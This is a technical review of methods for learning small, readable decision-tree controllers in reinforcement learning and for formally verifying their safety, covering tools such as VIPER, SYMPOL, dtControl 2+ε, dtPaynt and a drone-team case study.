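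| Controller | Average passengers in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| One tree of depth 10 | 147 |
| Random forest, 5 trees of depth 6 | 154 |
| Boosted forest, 100 trees of depth 10 | 158 |
| Neural network | 159 |

The single tree collected 8% fewer passengers than the network. Drift had little effect here, presumably because a wrong turn delays a taxi by only a few steps. Ross and colleagues' u is small in this case.

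The forest lost its advantage when Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used the trees to construct a new controller that also had to visit a petrol station every 30 steps. The new controller collected an average of 122 passengers with advice from the single tree and 96 with advice from the random forest.

A forest is also much harder to read because no single path leads to its decision. In the random forest, each tree votes for an action and the majority wins. Grafting could turn the five trees into one, but each can have 64 leaves, so the combined tree could have up to 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion. Deleting impossible branches would shrink it considerably, but probably not to a size anyone could read. For the taxi, a gain of seven passengers hardly seems worth the loss of readability.

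### Training the tree directly

Distillation optimises a neural network but then runs a tree that imitates it, so Topin and colleagues warn that the tree may perform far worse than the network. Training the tree directly by reinforcement learning would avoid this, but the usual methods need a controller whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. In a decision tree, a small change to a threshold either leaves the action unchanged or switches it abruptly.

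Early attempts to train trees directly did badly. Liu and colleagues trained one kind of tree this way on cart-pole, and it scored 21, compared with 148 for their distilled trees. Bastani and colleagues tried a method that repeatedly refits a tree during learning, and it reached only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 simulated runs.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) made it possible to update a whole tree by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. It does this with soft tests, which send a state partly left and partly right. The trained tree must be converted to ordinary tests before a person can read it easily, and this conversion can lose as much performance as distilling a network does.

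Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoid this step. Their method, SYMPOL, starts with a complete tree of fixed depth. Every inner node has a weight and a threshold for each variable, but tests only the variable with the highest weight. Each test gives a yes-or-no result when the tree chooses an action. When SYMPOL updates the parameters, it ignores the rounding to yes or no and treats the tests as smooth. The tree therefore has axis-aligned tests throughout training and needs no conversion at the end. A neural network estimates the value of each state during training, but the finished controller does not need it.

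Training a tree is less stable than training a network, because a new test at the root can send many states down different paths. SYMPOL therefore collects more simulated steps between updates as training goes on. Marton and colleagues report that it outperformed other tree-based methods and did about as well as neural networks in most tasks. Its trees had 50 nodes on average, which they compare with VIPER's 1,000. The comparison is a bit unfair to VIPER, which needed only three nodes for cart-pole, but large distilled trees are common on harder tasks.

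*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DTPO, an algorithm that trains a tree directly instead of distilling a neural controller. DTPO calculates how the controller's outputs should change, then uses the heuristics for learning regression trees to build a tree that moves them in that direction. It performed about as well as VIPER overall, and in four of 17 tasks, one of the tree methods beat the neural networks. These results are encouraging for trees but give little reason to prefer direct training to distillation.

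*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that SYMPOL can work with any gradient-based reinforcement learning method without changing that method. If so, anyone who can train a network in a simulator could train a small tree there instead. This is probably the better option for someone who only wants a readable controller and needs a very small tree, since distillation tends to lose the most at that size. But direct training produces a new controller with its own behaviour, so distillation is still needed to explain a network that is already in use or to preserve decisions that engineers have tested.

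## Making the tree smaller within a stated loss

Simulation can only estimate how much performance a tree distilled from a neural network loses, but the loss can be calculated if the robot has a model that a model checker can solve. The user can then set a limit on the loss and have software look for a small tree within it. Kinská and colleagues extended dtControl 2 to do this. Their tool, dtControl 2+ε, takes a model, an objective and a number ε, and returns an ε-optimal tree. The tree for the hillside robot shrinks from 33 nodes to 21 even at ε = 0, so many nodes in the exact tree did not improve performance. Some nodes in exact trees copy an arbitrary choice between equally good actions, and others specify actions in states where the choice doesn't matter.

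### Equally good actions

Suppose a robot has to cross an empty 10-by-10 grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, moving only up or right. Every route takes 18 moves. In the 81 cells away from the top and right edges, both moves are optimal, so there are 2⁸¹ optimal controllers. One of them goes up to the top row and then right, which takes a tree with three nodes. Another alternates between up and right like the colours of a chessboard, so each of the 81 cells needs its own leaf and the tree has at least 161 nodes. Both controllers are optimal, so a model checker could return either one.

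Andriushchenko and colleagues also found this on real benchmarks. For some models, the optimal controller computed by Storm does not fit in a tree of depth 5, but another optimal controller fits in a tree of depth 2.

Determinisation can exploit such ties, but Storm outputs only one action per state, so Kinská and colleagues use its values to build a permissive table. To ensure progress, they keep an optimal action only if it has some chance of reducing the distance to the goal. They measure this distance by searching backwards from the goal along optimal actions. For a pure safety objective, they keep all optimal actions.

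This rule can be too strict. For example, two neighbouring cells, s on the left and t on the right, have an exit at each end. Moving left from s or right from t reaches an exit, and the other two moves lead to the other cell. The rule allows only "left" in s and "right" in t, so the tree needs a test to distinguish them. But a robot that chooses at random in both cells also reaches an exit with probability 1, so the tool also allows "choose at random" in any state where all actions have the same value. A single leaf is then enough. The robot needs two moves on average instead of one, which doesn't matter if the objective is only to reach an exit.

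Allowing more actions also means the robot might reach more states, all of which the tree has to handle. The tool can therefore start from any of three tables: Storm's own controller, the full permissive table, or a permissive table restricted to the states that Storm's controller visits.

### States that need no decision

The tool then deletes states from the table, so that the learner can ignore them. Kinská and colleagues identify four kinds:

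- States that the robot can't reach from its initial state by following the table. For the hillside robot, these include the whole column x = 0.
- States in which the table allows every available action, including those with only one available action.
- "Dominated" states, from which the robot is certain to arrive at one particular later state whatever it does. If the objective counts rewards or costs, the total on the way there must also be the same for every route.
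- States with low agency, which means that nothing the robot does from then on makes much difference.

For a robot that has to reach a goal, agency is the gap between the best and worst chances of success:

agency(s) = max P(reaching the goal from s) − min P(reaching the goal from s)

Low agency and dominance are different properties. If the robot's only action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, its agency is 0, but it isn't certain to reach any particular later state. If its only action leads to a junction where one turn reaches the goal and the other a dead end, its agency is 1, but the state before the junction is still dominated and needs no decision.

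With the restricted permissive table and ε = 0, these deletions left a geometric mean of 0.13% of a model's states. Without the deletions for agency, dominance and states where every action is allowed, the trees before pruning were two to three times as large on average. A smaller table does not always produce a smaller tree, though, because the learner picks its tests greedily.

The guarantee applies only to a robot that starts in the initial state and behaves as the model predicts. In a deleted state, the tree still gives some action, but nobody has checked whether it is a good one. If someone picks up the hillside robot and puts it in the column x = 0, the 21-node tree may perform badly.

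### Spending the allowance

With ε above 0, the tool can also delete states whose agency is small but not 0. One might expect these losses to add up, as the losses per decision do in the bound for distilled trees. They don't, because agency already includes every later mistake. Kinská and colleagues prove this by grouping the robot's possible runs by the first low-agency state they reach:

total loss = Σ P(s is the first such state reached) × (loss from s onwards)

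Each loss is at most ε and the probabilities add up to at most 1, so the total is at most ε, however many such states the robot passes through.

In practice, deleting states for low agency uses little of the allowed loss. Raising ε from 0 to 0.01 hardly changed how many states the tool could delete this way. Most of the extra reduction came from simplifying the tree itself, which the tool does in three ways.

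dtControl 2+ε can weight the states when it scores a test, so that the tree separates important states first. The weight can be the number of times the robot visits the state in simulation (with a tiny positive weight for states it never visits), the state's agency, or the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. VIPER uses the same gap to choose its training data but gets it from a network's estimates, whereas dtControl 2+ε calculates it from the model.

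The tool can also stop splitting early, when most of the remaining states, by weight, have the same action. It then makes a leaf and labels it by a weighted vote. The entropy threshold starts at 0.5, which with two actions allows the minority action up to about 11% of the weight. The model checker Storm then computes the value of the finished tree. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool lowers the threshold by 0.1 and builds the tree again. If it needs a sixth attempt, the threshold is 0 and the tree follows the table in every remaining state. A weighted vote can choose a disastrous action for some states, but the tool rejects the tree if the resulting loss exceeds ε.

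Finally, the tool prunes the tree:

1. Find every test whose two branches are both leaves.
2. For each of these tests, make a copy of the tree with a single leaf in its place.
3. Compute the value of each copy with Storm.
4. Keep the copy with the best value if its loss is still at most ε, and repeat. Otherwise stop.

The safe pruning in Stratego+ only removes allowed actions, so it can't merge two leaves that have no action in common. Pruning within a stated loss can merge them, because the model checker measures the resulting loss. Early stopping, pruning and deleting states all count toward the same loss limit, since Storm always evaluates the whole tree.

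Pruning takes a lot of computing time. The tool prunes only trees with fewer than 50 nodes, and even these can take up to 156 model-checking runs. The procedure is also greedy, so it keeps two tests that could be harmlessly removed together if removing either one alone would cause too much loss.

In the benchmark tests, pruning cut tree size by 16–30% on average at ε = 0, depending on the starting table, and by 42–58% at ε = 0.01.

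The hillside robot's five-node tree comes from an allowance of 0.001. In some places, this tree sends the robot further uphill where the optimal controller would move right. The extra risk of sliding into an obstacle adds at most one failed mission per thousand, or about one every 2.7 years for a robot with one mission a day.

Whether a given ε is small depends on the task. If the best controller fails once in 1,000 missions, a tree within ε = 0.01 of it may fail 11 times. If the best possible chance of success is below ε, even a tree that never succeeds is within the allowed loss. For a rare but serious failure, the user should therefore choose ε relative to the best controller's failure rate.

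### Results on 38 benchmarks

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmarks, most of them network protocols and other distributed algorithms. In 34 of the benchmarks, the model had between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They regard a tree with at most 15 nodes as small enough to explain. The tool produced such a tree for 15 benchmarks at ε = 0, 28 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 30 at ε = 0.01.

The jump from 15 to 28 may partly reflect rounding errors. At ε = 0, the tool aborted on ten benchmarks because a second check showed that Storm's supposedly optimal controller wasn't exactly optimal. A tiny positive ε avoids this problem, so there is little reason to require ε = 0.

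The best trees were always smaller than those of dtControl 2, and more than 100 times smaller in 12 cases. The main competitor, dtNESt, repeatedly shrinks parts of a tree. The new trees were at most half the size of dtNESt's in 23 cases and less than a tenth the size in 10 cases.

These comparisons somewhat favor dtControl 2+ε. "Best" means the smallest tree from 12 configurations, although a selection of three also beat dtNESt in most cases and took about as long. dtControl 2+ε could also use the permitted loss, while dtNESt always ran at ε = 0 because it mostly crashed with larger values. dtControl 2+ε can also use conditions from the model's source code as tests. Such a condition may combine several comparisons, so a tree with fewer nodes may be no easier to read and may not be axis-aligned.

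### Trees with a single node

At ε = 0.01, 18 of the 38 trees consisted of a single leaf. Such a tree gives one action, *a*, for all states. Because a random choice replaces unavailable actions, the complete rule is "do *a* when it is available, and otherwise choose at random". The tree doesn't record when *a* is available, so the software that runs it has to supply this information.

In one example, five processes compete for a resource under a mutual exclusion protocol, and the objective is for process 1 to reach a certain step on its way to the resource. dtControl 2 needed 171,373 nodes to record a decision for every state. The new tool's tree is a single leaf, which moves process 1 from its state 1 to state 2 whenever possible. From there, process 1 reaches the required step with probability 1, whatever the scheduler does.

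In another protocol, ten processes pass tokens around until only one token is left. dtControl 2 produced a tree with 1,317 nodes, and dtNESt produced one with 719. Every possible schedule succeeds with probability 1, so the new tool deleted every state from the table, which left nothing to learn.

In cases like these, the tree reflects the objective as much as the controller. The token protocol always succeeds eventually, but some schedules might take much longer than others. If speed matters, the objective should include it. The choice of action did matter when two stations had to send messages over a shared channel in the shortest expected time. dtControl 2 needed 125 nodes, dtNESt needed 25, and the new tool needed five at ε = 10⁻⁶. The five-node tree lets station 1 finish if it is ready or transmitting and there is no collision, triggers collision detection if there is a collision, and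 otherwise turns to station 2. At ε = 0.01, the collision rule disappears, leaving three nodes.

The random fallback has to be acceptable on the real machine. Choosing at random between two network stations is harmless, but an engineer may not want a robot arm to choose randomly, even where the choice makes no difference in the model. The user can switch off the parts of the tool that rely on random choice, though the tree will probably be larger.

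### Searching for the best small tree

dtControl 2+ε starts from an optimal controller and its ties, then simplifies. This works less well if the best small tree follows a completely different plan. In the slippery maze, for example, the optimal controller is unique, so there are no ties to exploit, and the best tree of depth 2 takes a different route. To find such a tree reliably, the software has to choose the controller and the tree together.

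A better tree builder can't remove this limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a solver to look for the shallowest tree that represents a fixed optimal controller. For a larger maze, dtControl's tree had a depth of 14 and 280 tests. The solver proved that no tree of depth 6 represents the same controller, but then ran out of time.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* presents OMDT, which turns the whole problem into one mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable x(s,a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. OMDT maximises the total reward

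Σ x(s,a) · r(s,a)

subject to a balance condition for every state s′:

Σₐ x(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ x(s,a) · P(s′ | s,a)

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the last sum runs over all states and actions that can lead there. So far, this is a standard way to solve an MDP. OMDT adds yes-or-no variables that select a threshold for each test and an action for each leaf, and forces x(s,a) to be 0 unless the tree picks a in s.

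While it runs, the solver also maintains an upper limit on how well any tree of the permitted size could perform. A tree that reaches this limit is provably optimal. But every state adds variables and conditions, and Kinská and colleagues report that OMDT does not scale beyond depth 3. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) keeps the integer program but separates the model's dynamics from the tree's structure, so that the search can run in parallel and finish significantly faster.

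dtPaynt, the tool of Andriushchenko and colleagues, avoids solving everything at once. It works on families of trees, starting with all trees of a given depth:

1. For each state, determine which actions at least one tree in the family could choose there.
2. Compute the best controller that uses only these actions, ignoring whether it fits into a tree. No tree in the family can do better.
3. If this controller is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole family.
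4. Otherwise, ask a logic solver whether some tree in the family represents the controller. If so, that tree is the best in the family, so record it.
5. If not, split the family in two and repeat the process for each half.

In the maze, dtPaynt might split the trees of depth 2 into those that start by going up and those that start by going right. In general, it uses the solver to find a small set of decisions that no tree in the family can combine. It then looks for two trees that differ in one threshold, variable or action and together cover those decisions, and splits the family at that difference.

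If the search finishes, dtPaynt returns the best tree up to the given depth. The problem is NP-hard, and in most of the tests dtPaynt reached its 20-minute limit before the search finished. It then returns the best tree found so far, whose value is exact, though a better tree may exist. Kinská and colleagues found provably smaller trees in some cases where dtPaynt was supposed to minimise the depth, and they suspect an internal timeout or a bug.

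dtPaynt and OMDT did about equally well on models with fewer than 3,000 state-action pairs. On the larger ones, OMDT was never better. For three of these, dtPaynt came within 1% of the optimum while OMDT hardly improved on a single leaf.

The next table compares dtPaynt with dtControl on very large models. Tree size counts only tests. A score of 0 means the tree does as well as choosing actions at random, and 1 means it is optimal. dtControl's trees all score 1.

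| Model | States | Tests, dtControl | Tests, dtPaynt | Score, dtPaynt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token protocol, 20 processes | 1 million | 393,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual exclusion, 5 processes | 308,000 | 1,258 | 0 | 1 |
| FireWire, first version | 212,000 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| FireWire, second version | 1.1 million | 12 | 8 | 0.85 |
| Pac-Man | 853,000 | 144 | 6 | 0.76 |

Size matters less than whether a good small tree exists. The first two models need no tests. In the first FireWire model, dtPaynt's tree has more tests because the tool minimises depth, which fell from 7 to 4. In the second FireWire model, saving four tests doesn't seem worth losing 15% of the achievable improvement. For Pac-Man, the smaller tree might be useful as an explanation, but it would be a poor controller.

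When a good tree has to be deep, dtPaynt can still improve an existing one by replacing one branch at a time. Only the states that reach the branch matter, so each search is much smaller. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried this on a tree with 236 tests for a network model with 1.5 million states. In 30 minutes, dtPaynt examined 34 branches and replaced 24 of them. The final tree had 22 tests and lost no more than 1% of the optimal performance. The tree for a consensus protocol shrank less, from 841 tests to 452 in an hour.

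*Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into dtNESt. It alternates between dtControl, which learns a tree quickly, and dtPaynt, which shrinks its branches. dtNESt handled all but one of the 38 benchmarks of Kinská and colleagues, whereas dtPaynt alone solved 15. However, local search can't show that no smaller tree exists, and neither can dtControl 2+ε, which guarantees the loss but not the size. Applying dtNESt's branch replacement to the output of dtControl 2+ε is an obvious next step, but the prototype does not allow it yet.

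All these methods need a model whose probabilities the software can read. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) needs only a deterministic simulator. The user specifies the possible thresholds, a maximum tree size and a list of starting states. The program then tries all the trees within these limits and returns the one that reaches the goal fastest, or keeps a pole balanced the longest. If several are equally good, it returns the smallest.

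For a tree of fixed shape with n tests, the number of candidates is

(number of possible tests)ⁿ × (number of actions)ⁿ⁺¹

With four variables, ten thresholds each and two actions, there are about a million possible trees with three tests and 42 trillion with seven. The program therefore skips trees that would behave the same as one it has already tried. Suppose a tree tests whether x ≥ 1, and the smallest value of x that passed this test during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change any decision, so in a deterministic system the run would be identical. The program skips to x ≥ 3. It also stops a run as soon as that run can no longer beat the best one so far.

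For cart-pole with trees of depth 2, these shortcuts reduced the number of trees tried from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 to 0.2 seconds. Using 100 starting states instead of one increased the time only to 1.3 seconds, because a candidate that fails from one state needs no further runs. For mountain car at depth 3, however, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per variable raised the time from 6 seconds to over 7 minutes.

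The result is optimal only for the chosen thresholds and starting states. A tree that swings a pendulum up as fast as possible from 100 starting positions may still fail from another. One run per starting state also gives little evidence of how well the tree will control a robot whose wheels sometimes slip.

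## Proving properties of the tree

Each leaf of a decision tree gives one action for a box of states, so a proof about the tree can deal with the boxes one at a time. Neural networks are harder to divide up. Many consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit has two modes, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, and the regions where they apply have slanted borders.

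The simplest property to check is robustness, meaning how far the sensor readings can be off before the controller changes its action. The software takes every leaf with a different action and measures how far its box is from the current state. In the go/brake example, suppose the robot is at d = 5 with v = 0.5, so the tree's action is "go". Reaching the fast-braking box requires an error of more than 1 in the distance reading and at least 0.5 in the speed reading. The slow-braking box is 3 units away. The action therefore stays the same if each reading is off by less than 1.

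Bastani and colleagues computed this margin for VIPER's 769-node Atari Pong tree at five random states, which took just under 3 seconds per state. They also ran Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, on a network for the same game. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

Most useful properties, such as never hitting a wall, concern whole runs. To prove them, the verifier has to combine the tree with a model of the robot's motion, and the boxes alone no longer make the problem easy. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023), Schilling, Lukina and colleagues consider motion in which each action moves the state at a fixed velocity. Even for motion this simple, no algorithm can always decide whether a tree reaches its goal while avoiding unsafe states. With a time limit, the problem is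 decidable but PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Practical methods therefore restrict the model, limit the number of steps or sometimes fail to give an answer.

### Model checking the tree and the model together

If the model is an MDP with a finite number of states, adding the tree removes all the choices and leaves only the random transitions. The result is a Markov chain:

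P(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s, tree's action in s)

To find the probability p(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state from s, a model checker sets p to 1 in unsafe states and to 0 in states that can't lead to one. For every other state, it solves

p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · p(s′)

Suppose a robot on a slippery ramp falls off with probability 0.1 at each step, gets past the ramp with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. The probability p that it eventually falls satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.6p, so p = 0.25. Storm performs this kind of calculation when dtControl 2+ε prunes a tree.

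The result is exact for the model, apart from rounding, and covers runs of any length. The main obstacle is the number of states, which multiplies with every new variable. A tree is convenient because its tests translate directly into the model checker's language, but the calculation only needs one action per state, which a table or a neural network can also provide.

### Encoding the tree and the dynamics as constraints

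When positions and speeds are continuous, a solver such as Z3 can search for a run that violates a property without listing the states. The verifier creates variables for the state at each step. For every step and every leaf, it adds the condition that if the state is in the leaf's box, the next state follows from the leaf's action. It also adds the condition that the run violates the property. If Z3 proves that no values satisfy all the conditions, the property holds. If Z3 finds values that do, they describe a run that violates the property.

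Bastani and colleagues used this method on VIPER's 31-node tree for toy Pong, where the player must never let the ball past the paddle. Because a game can go on indefinitely, they proved that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within a fixed number of steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so 40 steps are enough for the trip down and back. If the claim holds for every start in the upper half, it applies again after each return, so the player never loses.

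The claim was false. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The tree had achieved a perfect score in simulation, so testing had not revealed the problem. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the faulty region, and the other makes the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the player never loses. Each check took under 5 seconds.

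Their proof for cart-pole is much weaker. It covers only the first ten steps and replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation. Ten steps last 0.2 seconds at the 0.02-second control period that Schilling and colleagues use for this task. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) later trained 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and sampled 100 million starting states. They found that 20 of the trees failed before step 200 in some runs. Those 20 include two of the three highest-scoring trees, both of which are provably safe for ten steps.

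Proofs that cover more time steps need larger formulas because each step requires another copy of the tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes computing the set of reachable states a few steps at a time, starting each calculation from the last set, instead of encoding the whole run at once. This makes each problem smaller, but approximation errors carry over from one calculation to the next.

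Bastani and colleagues also proved that a cart-pole tree is stable, meaning that the system settles at its target if it starts close enough. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is 0 at the target, positive elsewhere and always decreasing. Neither the original network nor its tree was stable, since training had only rewarded keeping the pole up. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a three-node tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, to imitate a classical controller. The proof for this tree took 3.9 seconds. It uses a polynomial approximation of the motion and covers starting states in which every variable is within 0.03 of the target.

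The stability proof is much simpler because it involves only the leaf around the target. Bastani and colleagues take the region where that leaf's formula is stable and keep only the part inside the leaf's box. This isn't quite enough, because a run that starts there can leave the box on its way to the target and come under another leaf's control. A sound proof needs a region of the form "Lyapunov function at most c" that fits entirely inside the box.

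### Following sets of states in continuous time

A check at each step can miss what happens between steps. Suppose a drone starts upwards at 3 metres per second and slows by 6 metres per second every second. Its height after t seconds is 3t − 3t² metres, which is 0 at the start and after one second, but 0.75 halfway through. If the controller acts once per second and the ceiling is half a metre above the starting point, checking only when the controller acts will miss the collision.

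Schilling and colleagues developed the first algorithm to verify tree controllers in continuous time. It follows whole sets of states through each control period:

1. Send the current set down the tree. If all of it lies on one side of a test, follow that branch. If it lies on both sides, cut it in two.
2. For each piece, compute a set that is certain to contain every state the robot passes through until the controller next acts, and another set for that moment itself.
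3. Check the first of these sets for unsafe states, and start the next period from the second.

Most of the difficulty comes from sets of states that straddle a border between leaves. Such a set has to be cut, and the pieces may get opposite actions, so they can move far apart and need cutting again. A tree with three leaves could in theory produce 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets over 25 control periods. In practice, a whole set usually takes the same branch. According to Schilling and colleagues, the amount of computation depends mainly on how often sets straddle a border, and less on the size of the tree.

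Cutting also loses precision because the algorithm first replaces the set with a box around it. Suppose position x and speed v both lie between 0 and 1, and the next position is x + v. A robot with speed 1 must now be at position 1 or beyond. But the smallest box around the new states covers positions from 0 to 2 and speeds from 0 to 1, so it includes a robot at position 0 with speed 1. Half of the box is made up of impossible states like this. They can cause false alarms but not missed dangers, so a "safe" result is still a proof.

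One of the trees they verified balances a pole on a cart:

```
if angle <= -0.014: push left
else:
    if angular velocity <= -0.201: push left
    else: push right
```

Eventually, the sets contained only states that earlier sets had already covered. No new states could appear after that, so the proof holds for unlimited time. On the same tree, a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches could not get past the fifth control period, when it first had to cut a set.

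The hardest example was a quadrotor that had to follow a path through a corridor. Schilling and colleagues trained a tree with 177 nodes on 500 decisions of a neural controller and verified it for all starting states at once. They give the verification time as 84 seconds in their results table but 6.5 minutes in the text. Other researchers had verified the original network in 2019, but had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The tree was clearly faster to verify, though we can infer little about newer tools from a comparison with one from 2019.

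Networks also have an advantage in this kind of analysis, because a network that outputs a continuous force usually responds similarly to similar states, so states that start close together stay close together. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a tree that had to swing the pole up from a hanging position.

### Grouping states with predicates

Predicate abstraction can also prove safety with no time limit. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the state, such as "d ≤ 1", and all states with the same answers form a group. The software draws an arrow from group A to group B if the controller can move the robot from at least one state in A to a state in B. If no path of arrows leads from the starting states to an unsafe group, the controller is safe.

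Suppose a robot moves towards a wall one cell at a time, starting at a distance of d = 10 cells. Its tree makes it go when d is at least 3 and stop at d = 2, but a fault in training makes it go at d = 1. The single predicate d ≤ 0, which means a crash, divides the states into two groups. An arrow leads from the safe group to the crash group because the robot would crash from d = 1. This is a false alarm, since the robot stops at d = 2 and never reaches d = 1. Adding the predicate d ≤ 1 puts d = 1 in a group of its own. The robot starts in the group d ≥ 2, and no arrow leaves that group, so the proof is complete. The same three groups would suffice if the robot started 10,000 cells away.

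Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method from networks to tree ensembles, which add up the scores from many trees and choose the action with the highest total. To decide whether to draw an arrow, the software searches for a state in the first group where the ensemble chooses the right action and that action leads to the second group. They used Veritas for this search, a solver for tree ensembles that accepts only box-shaped conditions. For a condition such as y − x = 3, they added trees that subtract a large penalty from the action's score wherever the condition fails, so that the ensemble can't choose that action there. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, but conditions usually have few variables.

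On all but the smallest problems, Veritas was at least ten times faster than general-purpose solvers. The ensembles were usually much faster to verify than the networks that had trained them. In several cases, the ensemble's proof took seconds, while the network's hadn't finished after 12 hours. The ensembles mostly performed as well as the networks, except in a logistics problem based on Airbus's transport of aircraft parts. Jain and colleagues discarded ensembles that had already failed in simulation, so their results don't show how often imitation produces a safe controller.

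*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) solved many of the same problems faster by storing whole sets of reached states as binary decision diagrams. The best version works out the ensemble's actions only for the states reached in the latest step. On one block-stacking problem, it took 12 seconds, compared with 2,118 for predicate abstraction. However, it solved 27 of 30 problems, only one more than predicate abstraction.

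### Verifying a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal carry out the whole process, converting trained networks into trees and checking the trees with a model checker. A team of drones has to find and capture three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid within 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell and sends one of 128 possible messages, which other drones within eight cells can receive. The main experiments used five drones.

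A drone observes 14 numbers, including its position and velocity. Trees trained on these numbers alone agreed with the networks in only 78.2% of sampled cases. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features: 15 about space, such as the distance to the nearest target, 20 about messages and 15 about the task. Adding the spatial features raised agreement to 89.4%, the message features to 94.7% and the task features to 97.9%. Farooq and Iqbal trained the trees with CART on 100,000 decisions from 1,000 runs of the networks. Each tree had roughly 1,800 inner nodes and used between 32 and 38 of the features.

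The next step was to translate the trees for the model checker PRISM, which works here with whole numbers. The test "distance at most 3.5" therefore becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid. Features that depend on the past, such as how varied the last five actions were, need extra variables to store those actions.

At each leaf, the resulting Markov chain takes the tree's action with a probability equal to the leaf's accuracy on new data, and otherwise takes a different action at random. This roughly represents the decisions that the tree gets wrong. The starting positions are also random.

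A joint model of five drones would have far too many states, so Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones in pairs. Each pair's model has about 160,000 reachable states. The other drones appear in it as random processes, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 separate runs. A collision always involves two drones, so

P(any collision) ≤ sum over all pairs of P(the pair collides)

Verification took 52 minutes for five drones, which form 10 pairs, and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, which form 21. For three drones, PRISM could also check the joint model, which gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the pairs.

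The trees met 16 of the 18 required properties, including all five for safety. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs. These are the results they compared:

| Property | Required | Trees, model checking | Networks, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Always keeping a minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
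| Capturing at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Capturing all targets in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The trees failed to capture all the targets often enough, and their drones did not divide up the roles clearly enough.

The total of 16 is doubtful. Another property requires a probability of at least 70% of capturing at least three targets, and Farooq and Iqbal count it as met. But there are only three targets, and all properties apply to the same 200 steps, so this seems to be the same event as capturing all of them, which has a probability of 43.8%.

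The collision figure also depends on the estimated behaviour of the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for 21 pairs. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, although they write that the total stays well below it. The true error is probably much smaller, because 0.08 points seems to be the change they measured in the total, not in each pair, but the 1% limit is still not proved for seven drones. They propose replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges, which would give a true upper bound, and expect this to raise the five-drone figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

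### From the tree to the network

A proof about a tree doesn't automatically apply to the network it imitates. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound for a run of H steps in which the tree and the network disagree in a share ε of decisions:

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + H · ε

If both controllers run from the same start with the same random events, their runs are identical until the first disagreement. The network can therefore fail where the tree succeeds only if they disagree at least once. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most H · ε, provided ε applies to the states on these runs.

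With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the added term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. If disagreements were independent, any given drone's tree would disagree with its network at least once in almost 99% of runs. The team has five trees, so the term for the whole team is 21. For the bound to prove that the network's collision probability is below 1%, each tree could disagree with its network in at most 7 out of a million decisions, compared with the actual 21,000.

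The bound is weak because it treats every disagreement as a crash. In the drone study, only 7% of disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone. Counting only those would lower the bound from 4.2 to about 0.3, which is still far too high. Leaving out the others would also be invalid, because a detour that looks harmless can lead to a collision later.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore rely on simulation to show that the results carry over to the networks. The safety figures for the trees and the networks differ by at most 0.6 points. Farooq and Iqbal describe these differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but each is larger than the interval they print, and the difference for minimum separation is about twice its interval, so the trees and networks probably behave a little differently. About 20 of the 10,000 network runs ended in a collision. This alone shows with roughly 95%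 confidence that the networks' collision probability in the simulator is below about 0.3%, and the proof about the trees adds little to that.

Other experiments show that either the tree or the original network can fail when the other does not. When VIPER's tree lost at toy Pong, the fault was in the tree, not the original network. In one experiment by Jain and colleagues, a network drove a small wheeled robot into a wall, but the tree ensembles trained on it were safe because they turned away at the last step, which Jain and colleagues call a coincidence. Someone who verified only those trees would have approved a dangerous network.

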